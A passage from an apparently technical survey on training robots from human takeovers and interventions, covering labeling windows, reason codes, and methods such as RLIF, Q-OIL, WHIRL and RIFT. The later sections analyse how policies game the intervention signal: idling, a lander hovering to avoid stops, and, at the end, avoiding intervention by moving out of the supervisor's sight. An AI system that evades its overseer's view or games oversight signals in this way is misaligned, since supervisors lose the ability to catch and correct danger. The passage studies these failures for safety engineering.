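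Experience also affects when people step in. Schwager and colleagues found in preliminary tests that drivers new to the system used it cautiously and corrected it to their taste only once they were familiar with it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and place a waypoint when they thought it needed help. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened, so differences in timing came from the participants. Novices stepped in earlier, citing cues such as the robot stalling, getting close to an obstacle or returning to explored ground. More experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover on its own.

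Only five participants were in the most experienced group. The statistical test appears to treat the 108 trials as independent, although each person contributed four, so it probably overstates the certainty of the difference. If the pattern holds, some states marked as unacceptable in one supervisor's log will be unmarked in another's. Pooling the logs without recording who was in charge would make the states the robot treats as dangerous depend on who was on shift.

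### Reaction delay and the window before a takeover

Even a takeover prompted by danger comes late. In the braking example, the supervisor decided to take over at 0.90 m, but half a second of reaction time delayed the recorded takeover until 0.40 m. A camera recording ten frames per second captures about five frames in that time. If only the takeover frame is labeled unsafe and all earlier frames are treated as acceptable, those five count as acceptable even though the supervisor had already decided to stop the robot.

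Methods therefore mark a window before the takeover. Expert Intervention Learning also marks most of the correction, because a person who has just taken over needs time to get the robot out of trouble.

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a window of variable length. Their system adjusts a car's speed along a route after each drive, according to where the driver used the pedals. It stretches each correction backwards by the formula

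d′ = d − 0.5(d_end − d),

where d is a position during the correction and d_end is where the correction ended. If a driver held the pedal from 100 m to 140 m along the route, the new profile starts at 80 m and still ends at 140 m. The stretch can cover at most three seconds of driving.

The researchers chose the factor of 0.5 by inspecting data from earlier trials. This factor makes the window proportional to the length of the correction, which has no obvious connection to how late the driver reacted. A driver who reacts quickly but stays on the pedal for a long time gets a longer window than one who reacts slowly and taps it briefly. That may be good enough for comfort, since a driver who dislikes the new speed can correct it on the next trip, but it would be a poor way to locate the edge of an unsafe set.

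The window can be too short or too long. A window of 0.2 seconds in the braking example covers only the last 0.20 m before the takeover. The frames between 0.90 m and 0.60 m still count as acceptable, so the robot learns that it can get 0.30 m closer than the point at which the supervisor objected. A window of three seconds reaches back to 3.40 m, where the robot was doing nothing wrong, so it may learn to stop far too early or to avoid approaching obstacles at all. The window should also be set in seconds rather than metres, because during a half-second delay the robot travels 0.5 m at 1 m/s but 1 m at 2 m/s.

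Choosing the right window still doesn't recover the supervisor's safety margin. Two supervisors can leave identical logs, with braking starting at 0.40 m, for different reasons. One may have wanted the robot to brake at 0.90 m but reacted slowly. The other may have known their own reaction time and decided at 0.90 m so that braking would start at 0.40 m. With a stopping distance of 0.25 m, the first wanted a reserve of 0.65 m and the second was content with 0.15 m. Asking experts afterwards how late they were, as Zhu and colleagues did, could help to distinguish the two.

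### How many labels are wrong

Suppose a robot's log contains 100 human takeovers. Danger prompted 30 of them, and the other 70 happened because the robot had stalled or the supervisor disliked its style. If the ten frames before each takeover are labeled unsafe, the dataset gains 1,000 unsafe labels, and at least the 700 from those other takeovers are wrong. If the ten-frame window is also too long, so that half the frames before the dangerous takeovers were safe, 850 labels are wrong.

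Collecting more takeovers of the same kind won't help. With 1,000 takeovers, 7,000 of 10,000 labels would be wrong. The errors also don't cancel out as random noise might, because the mislabelled frames resemble one another. Many show a robot standing still or moving slowly. A model trained on them could learn that standing still is the most reliable sign of danger, and a safety controller using this model might push the robot to keep moving when it ought to wait.

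### When nobody takes over

The rest of the log may still contain unsafe behavior. The road study offers some support for labeling it all as safe, since 13 of the 17 drivers agreed that they were satisfied with the car outside the situations where they intervened. But those drivers were steering the whole time and had to watch the road. They were also rating their satisfaction, and a driver can be satisfied with a car that is following too closely.

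Supervisors with other work to do are less reliable. In the user study in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants had to classify objects while supervising a robot and reported difficulty dividing their attention. They relied mainly on visible signs such as the robot stopping, slowing down or revisiting places it had already explored. A robot moving quickly towards a hazard would show none of these signs. Participants found alerts most useful as a reminder to look back at the robot when the other task had absorbed them.

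Some invented numbers show how much the supervisor's attention matters. Suppose 5% of moments are dangerous, and a supervisor takes over in 60% of the dangerous moments and 5% of the safe ones. When no takeover happens, the probability of danger is

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2%.

The lack of a takeover has cut the 5% risk by a little more than half. With an attentive supervisor who catches 95% of dangerous moments, the risk would fall to about 0.3%. With a distracted one who catches 20%, it would fall only to 4.2%, even though the log looks the same in all three cases.

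Some people wait to see whether the robot recovers, as Zhu and colleagues' experts and Jiang and colleagues' more experienced participants did. If it does recover, the log contains an unmarked near miss, the same problem that inattention causes. It is safer to leave frames without an intervention unlabelled by default, and to label a state "safe" only if someone has reviewed it or a physical calculation, such as stopping distance, can confirm it.

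### Instructions, reason codes and separate controls

The easiest remedy is to tell operators what takeovers are for. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a window into a wall opening with 2 mm of clearance on each side. The operator could take over when the robot was heading for a state from which it seemed unlikely to finish safely, but not to correct "mild sub-optimality". The researchers also distinguish *safety takeovers*, which prevent such states, from *coverage interventions*, in which the operator deliberately demonstrates a recovery from a rare but low-risk situation. In three hours of training, the operator was in control for only 12 minutes in one experiment and 15 in the other.

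This rule is better at excluding fussy takeovers than at identifying dangerous ones. Its cues include stalled insertion and repeated attempts, but a window jammed in its frame may not endanger anyone. Takeovers prompted by danger and those prompted by a stuck part both enter the training data as ordinary transitions. The study also had only one operator, who recorded the demonstrations too, so it can't show whether other people would apply the rule the same way. If an engineer wants labels for physical danger, the instruction should name the harms: contact with a person, a collision, excessive force or a falling load.

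A strict rule has a drawback, because a robot that is stuck but harmless still needs help. The operator should be able to give that help and record it as help. Schwager and colleagues' road study shows that recording reasons is practical even at about 20 interventions per drive. After handing control back, each driver dictated to a phone what they had done, the situation, the reason and, where it was a matter of preference, what they would have liked instead. The researchers asked for this because earlier attempts to infer reasons from vehicle data alone had given ambiguous results. However, they had to drop 9 of the 26 participants for reasons that included poor annotations and faulty data loggers.

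For a mobile robot, a short list of codes could replace the dictation. The list below adapts the drivers' reasons and gives danger its own code.

| Reason | Example | How to label the frames before the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | the robot is closing on an obstacle at 1 m/s | unsafe, over a window that allows for reaction delay |
| No progress | the robot has stopped 3 m from the obstacle | no safety label; use them to improve the task |
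| Preference | the robot takes a bend more slowly than the supervisor likes | no safety label |
| Wrong sensor or map data | the robot brakes for an obstacle that isn't there | no safety label unless the error also created a danger |
| Accidental or unknown | someone knocks the controller | leave out |

Codes still help a great deal when operators sometimes choose the wrong one. If operators choose correctly between "danger" and "anything else" 90% of the time, then of the 100 takeovers above, they would code 27 of the 30 dangerous ones and 7 of the other 70 as danger. The dataset would then have 340 unsafe labels, of which 70 would be wrong, or about 21% instead of 70%. Operators would also miscode three dangerous takeovers, which is a reason to leave the remaining frames unlabelled instead of calling them safe.

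In Schwager and colleagues' simulator study, the car learned from every intervention without working out why the driver had taken over. Some interventions were unintentional, and the affected drivers found the wrongly learned behaviour irritating and hard to undo. The researchers recommend classifying interventions automatically and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place over several trips. Repetition is a sensible test of preference, but it would exclude the most important safety interventions, because a driver may brake only once for a child running into the road.

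One takeover can also contain two different acts. The supervisor in our example brakes to a stop 0.15 m from the obstacle to protect the robot, then reverses to 1 m to help it continue with the task, and hands back control. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish safe-state recovery, which removes the immediate hazard, from task recovery, which makes the goal achievable again. Labelling the whole correction as a response to danger would suggest that the robot should reverse 0.85 m whenever it has stopped safely. The two acts are easy to record separately if the supervisor has a stop button for protection and a joystick for everything after it.

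Engineers with a good simulator can also check the reason an operator gave for taking over. Jiang and colleagues ran their simulation forward after each intervention to see how much ground the robot went on to cover. Engineers can use the same technique to restore the state just before a takeover and leave the policy in control. If the robot hits the obstacle, the operator was right to call the situation dangerous. If it stops by itself, the operator may still have been right, because the real floor might have been more slippery than the simulated one.

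## Turning takeovers into a training signal

Once an engineer knows who took over and why, they still have to decide what the policy should learn from it. A takeover provides several kinds of evidence: what the robot did beforehand, when the person stepped in, what they did with the controls, and how the episode ended. Training methods differ mainly in which of these they use.

The braking robot illustrates the differences. Its approach consists of ten steps of an eighth of a second each. The robot drives at 1 m/s until the supervisor takes over at the start of step 7, and it stops at the end of step 10.

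| Start of step | In control | Distance to obstacle | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot | 1.15 m | 1 m/s | |
| 3 | robot | 0.90 m | 1 m/s | the supervisor decides to act |
| 6 | robot | 0.53 m | 1 m/s | last action before the takeover |
| 7 | supervisor | 0.40 m | 1 m/s | braking begins |
| 8 | supervisor | 0.29 m | 0.75 m/s | |
| 9 | supervisor | 0.21 m | 0.50 m/s | |
| 10 | supervisor | 0.17 m | 0.25 m/s | the robot stops 0.15 m short |

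Cloning the correction, as in HG-DAgger, uses only steps 7 to 10. The policy gets four examples of braking, the earliest at 0.40 m, and no sign that driving on at 0.53 m was a mistake. If it copies them faithfully, it will drive to 0.40 m at full speed and then brake, reproducing the supervisor's half-second delay as if it were part of the skill.

### Penalising the start of a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid getting into that position, which copying the braking won't teach it. The method uses *reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0.

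The algorithm estimates the total future reward from each step, with later rewards discounted. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a penalty of −1 at step 6 counts as −0.9 at step 5, −0.729 at step 3 (0.9³ = 0.729) and −0.59 at step 1. The estimate therefore includes part of the penalty at the moment when the supervisor decided to act, and nobody has to choose how many earlier steps to penalize.

These values are also easier to revise than labels. The −0.729 at step 3 is a forecast of what happens if the robot keeps following its current policy. If a later policy brakes at 0.65 m and the supervisor does not take over, the forecast for step 3 rises towards zero, whereas an "unsafe" label on that frame would stay in the dataset.

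How far back the penalty reaches depends on the length of a step. At 30 steps per second, the same half-second delay puts 14 steps between the decision and the penalty. With the discount still at 0.9, only −0.23 would reach the decision, so an engineer who changes the control rate should change the discount too.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one. Ignoring learning error, DAgger's bound is the gap between the best policy and the person's own actions. RLIF's bound is the smaller of that gap and the gap between the best policy and the standard by which the person judges the robot. If the best policy scores 100, and a person can recognise behaviour worth 95 but can only perform at 60, the bound is 40 points for DAgger and 5 for RLIF. The proof assumes that the person usually intervenes when the robot's action is worse than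 their own, by the person's standard, by more than a set amount.

For the simulated tests, the researchers built supervisors that follow this rule. The tasks were rotating a pen with a robot hand and controlling two legged robots, a walker and a hopper. The table gives the results for the best and worst simulated supervisors on each task, where a score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers follow the rule | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
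|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With well-timed takeovers, RLIF scored over 100 on the hopper even though its supervisor scored about 15. With random timing, RLIF lost most of its advantage on the walker and did about as well as its supervisor. On the hopper, it still reached 75 with random timing and a poor supervisor, so something other than the timing must also have helped there.

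The weak supervisors in these tests controlled the robot poorly, but their interventions were well timed because a separate and much better value function decided when to intervene. When Luo and colleagues made that function less accurate, the trained policies got worse. On a physical arm with a human operator, RLIF inserted a peg with 1.5 mm of tolerance in every trial after about 20 minutes of training, and unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

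RLIF did less well when Teegavarapu and colleagues compared algorithms with human supervisors. It failed to learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. One possible reason is that its theory assumes people react to single bad actions, not to stalled progress.

The penalty is also the same regardless of why the person stepped in. A robot that has stalled 3 m from the obstacle gets the same −1 as one about to hit it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines what conditions on the timing of interventions would let a robot recover the best policy.

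### Using the steps that nobody interrupted

RLIF gives the untouched steps a reward of zero and lets the algorithm estimate their value. Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats the person's decision not to intervene as evidence. As Schwager and colleagues describe it, a state is good if the person let the robot carry on, but bad states begin shortly before the takeover and end shortly before the person hands control back. If "shortly" means two steps before the takeover and one before the hand-back, then steps 1 to 4 are good and steps 5 to 9 are bad.

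Training turns these judgements into constraints on a value function. One way to write them is with a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s and a threshold B:

- C(s, a) ≤ B in good states
- C(s, a) > B in bad states.

Suppose B is 0.5 and the network currently estimates a cost of 0.3 at both step 2 and step 6. Step 2 already satisfies its constraint, so it causes no change. At step 6, training has to push the estimate above 0.5. Because a good step only has to satisfy its constraint, the policy can still find a better action there, whereas cloning the step would tie the policy to the action the robot took.

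A state can be labeled bad without being in the unsafe set. The robot could still stop in time at each of steps 5 to 9. At step 9, it needs about 0.06 m and has 0.21 m. The boundary between good and bad reflects what this supervisor would tolerate, shifted by the engineer's choice of window, and it gives a robot that is already braking the same label as one that isn't. Dangerous steps can also be labeled good when the supervisor is distracted.

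Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues presented in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023), also uses the steps where the person did not take over, but it still trains by behavior cloning and gives samples different weights. *UniIntervene++* describes it as treating takeovers both as corrections to copy and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot.

In a hypothetical dataset with 900 steps of the robot's own driving and 100 steps of correction, the corrections contribute 10% of the training signal without weighting. If each correction step counts 5 times and each of the robot's steps counts 0.56 times, the corrections contribute half. An engineer can also give steps 5 and 6 a weight of zero, so that the policy doesn't copy the approach that alarmed the supervisor.

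However, a weight of zero only removes an example. The policy is no longer trained to drive on at 0.53 m, but it isn't trained not to, and a network trained on steps 1 to 4 may well drive on there anyway. The constraints in Expert Intervention Learning, by contrast, push the policy away from the robot's behaviour at that point. Korkmaz and Bıyık criticise both approaches for using the lack of an intervention without modelling why the person chose not to intervene.

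### Letting a task reward judge the correction

All the methods so far trust the person's timing or actions. Other methods add a reward for completing the task, which lets the robot learn whether a correction helped.

HIL-SERL does this with two *replay buffers*, which are stores of past steps for reuse in training. All the steps in the episode go into the online buffer. The corrections (steps 7 to 10) also go into a second buffer, which starts out with the demonstrations. Each training batch draws from both buffers, so corrections appear more often in training than they did in the episodes. Suppose corrections make up 10% of the online buffer and half of the second buffer. If each buffer supplies half the batch, 30% of the samples are corrections.

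This scheme does not penalize the takeover itself. The supervisor's braking gains value only if the robot later completes the task, and driving on at step 6 counts as bad only if it makes completion less likely. If the supervisor always rescues the robot and then finishes the task, the recorded approach can end in a full reward.

*UniIntervene++* used HIL-SERL as a baseline on five real manipulation tasks. HIL-SERL averaged 83.67% success, ranging from 75% on towel folding to 90% on inserting a USB plug, but had a human intervention rate of 54.03% during training. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' comparison, neither HIL-SERL nor RLIF learned within the step limit.

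Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL as a remedy. It adds a bonus b to every step of a correction, which encourages the robot to try what the person tried without forcing it to copy them exactly. This seems sensible because many of the corrections in their human study were poor, but a simple bonus can backfire, as the braking episode shows.

Let b be 0.5 and the discount 0.9, and suppose the episode brings no task reward. A *critic* is a network that estimates future reward. A single critic that includes the bonus gives step 7 a value of

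0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 1.72.

Step 6 has a value of 0.9 × 1.72 ≈ 1.55 because it leads to step 7, and step 3 has a value of about 1.13. The robot learns that driving at the obstacle leads to high reward, because a person will brake.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward r. The optimistic critic learns towards the target

r + b + γ·Q_task(s′),

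where γ is the discount, s′ is the next state and Q_task is the task critic's estimate. Outside a correction, b is zero. Because the future part of the target always comes from the task critic, the bonus can't travel backwards. Steps 7 to 10 are each worth 0.5, while steps 1 to 6 are worth nothing. The policy learns to maximise the optimistic critic's estimate, and a small cloning term also pulls it towards the corrections.

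Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the problem on a 20 × 20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck on the way to its goal. On simulated manipulation tasks, Q-OIL's success stayed stable as they varied b from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version failed when b was high.

They argue that the bonus fades by itself, because corrections become a smaller share of the buffer as people step in less often. But an old correction still carries the bonus each time it is sampled for training. Whether the bonus fades therefore depends on whether the robot returns to similar states on its own and dilutes the old samples with new data.

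In simulated tasks with the progress-based supervisor, Q-OIL learned faster than cloning, Sirius, RLIF and HIL-SERL. With one person supervising a physical arm on three tasks, its success rate was 10% to 50% higher than the baselines', and it took almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a general-purpose policy on two tasks that need both arms. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while a baseline that combined reinforcement learning with cloning never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 for the baseline, but 10 trials are too few to be confident of a difference.

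None of these scores shows whether the robot learned what to avoid. Q-OIL's bonus encourages the robot to brake at a given point but doesn't penalize the approach that made braking necessary. Its task critic could penalize that approach if the task reward included a penalty for contact, but in these experiments the reward was for success.

### Clumsy hand-overs

A person who has just taken over may need a moment before doing anything useful. This delay is worst on humanoid robots, where the operator's whole body has to match the robot's pose. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid that puts bread into a toaster and wipes a whiteboard, and an operator who takes over using a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset. When a supervisor expects a failure, the robot pauses while the operator copies its pose. Even skilled operators then often hesitate or pull the hand back.

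ROVE splits the episode into the robot's own attempt, an *adaptation* stage and a recovery. It gives a reward of −500 at the end of the adaptation stage, the same penalty as for a failed attempt without help. Every other step gets −1, except a successful final step, which gets 0. Suppose our supervisor had fumbled during steps 7 and 8, the adaptation stage, and then completed the task in steps 9 and 10. The remaining reward would be −1 from step 9, −501 from step 8 and −508 from step 1. The fumbling counts as part of the failure because the penalty comes after it, and the full penalty carries back to step 1 because rewards are not discounted.

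ROVE's critic then learns from these rewards using an *expectile*, an average that gives more weight to outcomes above the current estimate than to those below it. If half the recorded attempts from a near-failure state end at −500 and half at −50, the ordinary average is −275. With a weight of 0.9 above the estimate and 0.1 below, the expectile is −95.

That is useful for learning a good recovery from a mixture of good and bad ones, but it underestimates danger, because a state that leads to failure half the time gets almost the same value as one that leads to success. An engineer who wants to know which states to avoid should train a separate critic that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

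Over three rounds of data collection and training, the success rate rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 trials on the whiteboard task and from 17 to 26 out of 30 on the toaster task. A policy trained by cloning all the corrections did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated, much as its operators had.

The evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation stage is weaker. With other settings the same, *ROVE* succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%) when the penalty came after adaptation and 10 of 20 (50%) when it came at the start of the takeover, a difference of only three successes.

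*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) addresses the same problem by discarding data. Up to 96 robots trained a shared policy. During an initial HG-DAgger stage, the policy learned from chunks of about one second in which every action came from the person. The system discarded the first few chunks of each takeover to remove hesitation and abrupt movements.

This makes sense for packing phones, but it could remove the most important part of an emergency. If a chunk is two steps long and the filter drops the first chunk of the takeover, the braking at step 7 disappears from the training data, and the policy trains only on steps where the robot is already slowing down.

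Two other parts of the process could have a similar effect. The system stored only successful episodes, so it would discard a takeover that prevented a collision if the task was left unfinished. It also ignored the highest-loss samples in each batch, after an inspection found a high-loss tail of about 5% to 10%. A sudden stop is rare in ordinary work, so the policy is likely to predict it badly, which produces a high loss. The researchers caution that a high loss doesn't prove a human action was wrong. Before using such filters, an engineer should exempt any takeover that the operator coded as dangerous.

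After this initial stage, the fleet stopped using human corrections. The robots learned from their own successful episodes, with extra practice on segments that resembled the seconds before a failure. Final success rates on five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%, measured over 120 trials per task on robots that had not supplied training data. With 96 robots, success on phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. This reliability is impressive, but the gains come mostly from the later stage, so we can't tell from them whether the hand-over filter helped.

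### Predicting the next takeover

Dropping the start of a takeover loses information about its timing, whereas WHIRL relies on that information. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used WHIRL to train a robot hand with 16 joints to pick up and place objects and to open a drawer. An operator pressed a foot pedal to take over. A *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, learned to predict whether the pedal would be down one step later, along with the next state, the reward and the end of the episode.

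When the policy chooses an action, its training objective subtracts 0.4 times the predicted probability of a takeover. If the model predicts a probability of 0.9 at step 6, the penalty for driving on is 0.36. The penalty applies only to the policy's objective, not to the critic's estimate of future reward. Yin and colleagues reason that the prediction reflects an operator's habits as well as real risk. If the critic's estimate included the penalty, its effect could spread back through the episode and make the robot avoid even harmless approaches.

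However, the model predicts takeovers only one step ahead. At step 3 the takeover is still four steps away, so the correct predicted probability of a takeover at the next step is close to zero and the policy receives no penalty. This does no harm in the braking example, because a robot that brakes at step 6 stops about 0.28 m short of the obstacle. But if a slower supervisor takes over at 0.10 m, the robot is already inside the unsafe set one step earlier, at 0.225 m. The warning then comes too late, whereas RLIF's penalty would also reach the steps where braking could still help.

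The labels are also ambiguous. The pedal stays down throughout the correction, so the model learns to predict a takeover after steps 7, 8 and 9 as well as after step 6. It may therefore assign the same risk to the supervisor's braking as to the robot's failure to brake, and the critic would have to distinguish the two.

After training, the robots worked without human help, and the researchers counted drops, timeouts and leaving the workspace as failures. In 130 trials across five tasks, WHIRL succeeded 122 times. A baseline that trained on takeovers without a world model succeeded 93 times, and one trained by reinforcement learning without takeovers succeeded 95 times. Training on takeovers without a world model therefore brought no visible gain in final success over using no takeovers.

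It is less clear how much of WHIRL's gain came from predicting takeovers. When Yin and colleagues switched off the takeover penalty on two tasks, the operator had to control the robot for a larger share of the training. They did not report final success for this version, so other parts of the world model may account for some of the 29 extra successes. Each result also comes from a single training run with one operator, and the researchers note that the model may need recalibration for a more or less cautious operator.

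### What each method needs from the person

The methods make different demands on the supervisor, and the braking episode shows what each one concludes about the robot's own part in it.

| Method | Needs good timing | Needs good corrections | Conclusion about steps 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the correction (HG-DAgger) | no, but copies late reactions | yes | none |
| Fleet study, takeover stage | no | yes, after the first moments | none |
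| Sirius | yes | yes | copy them, with weights that depend on the takeover |
| RLIF | yes | no | avoid whatever led to the takeover |
| Expert Intervention Learning | yes | no, for its good and bad labels | steps 1 to 4 acceptable, 5 and 6 bad |
| WHIRL | yes | no, for its takeover penalty | avoid step 6 |
| ROVE | yes | only some of them | a failed attempt |
| HIL-SERL | no | helpful | whatever the task reward implies |
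| Q-OIL | no | roughly useful ones | whatever the task reward implies |

Teegavarapu and colleagues say HIL-SERL makes minimal assumptions about how people intervene, while *ROVE* lists it among methods that treat corrections as optimal. Both descriptions have some basis. The task reward can eventually expose a bad correction, but until then the second buffer makes the robot train on it more often. If robot time is limited, the reward may not expose it soon enough.

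RLIF, Expert Intervention Learning, WHIRL and ROVE all penalise the robot's behaviour before a takeover in some way. Whether that penalty carries information about danger depends on why people stepped in. WHIRL's is the most likely to, because its operator followed a fixed rule of taking over only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. Cloning, Sirius, the fleet study's takeover stage, HIL-SERL and Q-OIL mainly teach the robot how to continue or finish the task. They can make a robot safer if it learns to recover earlier, but they produce the same kind of training example whether the robot had stopped or was about to crash.

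An engineer who records reason codes can treat takeovers differently. If a takeover is coded as "danger", the engineer could penalize the step before it, as in RLIF. If it is coded as "no progress", the engineer could add a bonus to the correction, as in Q-OIL, and leave the rewards for earlier steps unchanged. The stalled robot 3 m from the obstacle would then learn how to get moving again without also learning that 3 m is too close.

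## What a robot learns when it is trained to avoid takeovers

Penalising a robot for the step before a takeover, as RLIF does, trains it to act in ways that don't prompt the person to intervene. Safe behaviour avoids the penalty, but so does anything else the person doesn't object to, including doing nothing.

Suppose the braking robot's job is to drive up to the obstacle and park, and its supervisor presses a stop button only when the robot comes within 0.1 m. The supervisor never stops a robot that parks 0.30 m away, one that parks 0.11 m away, or one that stands still at 3 m. If training counts only the stops, all three get the same score.

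### The policies that nobody stops

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa work out what determines the size of this set of policies. They model the supervisor as a function φ(s, a), the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action a in state s. In the example, φ is 1 within 0.1 m of the obstacle and 0 elsewhere.

A policy's intervention rate depends on how often it reaches each pair of state and action. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of its time that the policy spends on a pair, with later steps counting for less. The rate is then

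I = Σ ρ(s, a) φ(s, a),

summed over all pairs, and training searches for policies that make I as small as possible.

Each policy's list of ρ values gives the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a convex shape with flat sides. Because I is a weighted sum of the coordinates, the points that minimize I form one face of the shape, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side.

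The size of the face, the set of policies that avoid intervention, depends on when the supervisor steps in. If they step in every time the robot's action differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids intervention, and the face is a corner. If they step in only for one bad action in one particular state, the face contains a very large number of policies, many of them useless.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies that avoid intervention. When this difference is small, any such policy is nearly as good as the best one. In our example, if parking near the obstacle is worth 10 points and standing still is worth 0, the difference is at least 10, so the lack of stops is almost no evidence of whether the robot does its job.

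Avoiding the supervisor's stops can still teach the robot about its own braking. At 1 m/s, the robot needs 0.25 m to brake to a halt. If it is still moving at that speed 0.30 m away, the supervisor hasn't reacted yet, but the robot will come within 0.1 m whatever it does, and the supervisor will stop it. Policies on the face therefore brake earlier, by 0.35 m at 1 m/s and by 1.10 m at 2 m/s. We constructed the unsafe set in the same way, but with contact as the limit instead of the supervisor's 0.1 m line. A robot that learned to avoid stops at several speeds would therefore brake earlier when driving faster, unlike one that copied a single braking point, but it would have no reason to keep more than 0.1 m in reserve.

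### The lander that stayed in the air

Pronovost and colleagues saw this problem in Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too quickly near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the stops by keeping away from the ground altogether. Its behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect if many policies score equally well on the objective.

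RLIF's reinforcement learning algorithm gives a small bonus for varied actions, to encourage exploration. Once a policy has eliminated the stops, only this bonus is left to optimise, and it has nothing to do with landing. If the bonus is too large, training can even increase the intervention rate. On a simulated running robot, RLIF produced a policy that bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

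### RIFT: choosing the policy closest to an earlier one

The proposed remedy, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀, such as one cloned from demonstrations. Each step that triggers an intervention gets a reward of −1. RIFT also subtracts from the reward a small weight ω times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and π₀, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from those of π₀. This penalty selects a policy that resembles π₀ from among those that avoid intervention.

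A version with a single decision shows the effect. Suppose the braking robot picks one of four plans at the start of each run. RIFT's best policy then gives each plan a probability proportional to

π₀(plan) × e^(−φ(plan)/ω).

The formula for RLIF is the same, except that every plan starts with equal probability. The table uses ω = 0.1 and an invented prior.

| Plan | Does the supervisor stop it? | Prior policy | RLIF | RIFT |
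|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still at 3 m | no | 1% | 33% | 1% |
| Park at 0.30 m | no | 60% | 33% | 86% |
| Park at 0.11 m | no | 9% | 33% | 13% |
| Drive on until the supervisor acts | yes | 30% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

RIFT removes the plan that the supervisor objects to and scales up the others in proportion. The robot usually keeps its 0.30 m reserve, but only because it already did so under the prior. If it had usually parked at 0.11 m under the prior, it would still do so after RIFT. The supervisor's stops also wouldn't correct a prior that had learned to brake at the strip of tape.

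Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this kind of objective has a lower intervention rate than the prior, or an equal one if the prior's is already the minimum. The guarantee doesn't cover collisions that nobody tries to stop. They also prove that when several different policies avoid intervention, no rule for choosing among them picks the best one for every task.

In their main experiments, the supervisor was a program that stopped the robot when its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. RIFT consistently outperformed RLIF on the lander, the running robot and a two-legged walker. The gap was widest when the threshold was lenient and the prior was good. The researchers then made the lander's supervisor late or unreliable, with these results after training:

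| Supervisor | Successful landings, RLIF | Successful landings, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time and reliable | 62–66% | 99% |
| 16 steps late | 39% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops 90% of good landings | 67% | 91% |
| Needlessly stops 99% of good landings | 59% | 61% |

Late stops hurt RLIF because the penalty falls on steps long after the mistake. RIFT can use the prior to fill in what the stops don't specify. Unnecessary stops harm RIFT more than missed ones, because an unnecessary stop ends the run before the robot can observe what would have followed.

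These results depend on a useful prior. The priors were clones of an expert policy trained on the true reward, so they already contained a good deal of information about how to land. A prior trained only to avoid intervention landed almost half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully change that. Every supervisor was also simulated, so the experiments don't show whether RIFT works equally well with a tired person's mistakes.

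### Dangers that the supervisor never notices

RIFT landed 95% of the time even when the supervisor missed 99% of mistakes, because the misses were random. The average penalty for a bad step fell from 1 to 0.01, but every kind of bad step still drew some penalties over many runs.

People's misses are often less random. A supervisor watching the front camera will never see the robot's trailing cable sweep across a walkway behind it. φ is then zero for that danger, and more hours of supervision add no information about it. The robot will avoid the danger only if the prior policy happens to do so.

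In another example, from Pronovost and colleagues, some of the lander's supervisors reacted only to horizontal criteria. RIFT learned to avoid the stops and usually reached the landing area, but when it failed, it crashed into the ground, which those criteria didn't cover.

A supervisor can also be stricter than the demonstrator. In another test, the stopping rule applied to descent speeds that the expert used. RIFT's policies approached the pad more slowly than the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt when the first failed. Interventions can therefore teach a robot to be more cautious than its demonstrator, if the supervisor intervenes consistently and the robot has a safe way to finish the task.

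### Avoiding the danger or avoiding the stop

In the cases so far, the robot could avoid intervention only by changing how it did its job. It might also be able to avoid intervention by driving out of the supervisor's sight, for instance behind a shelf. Because φ depends on what the supervisor sees, a dangerous route out of sight can have a φ of zero.

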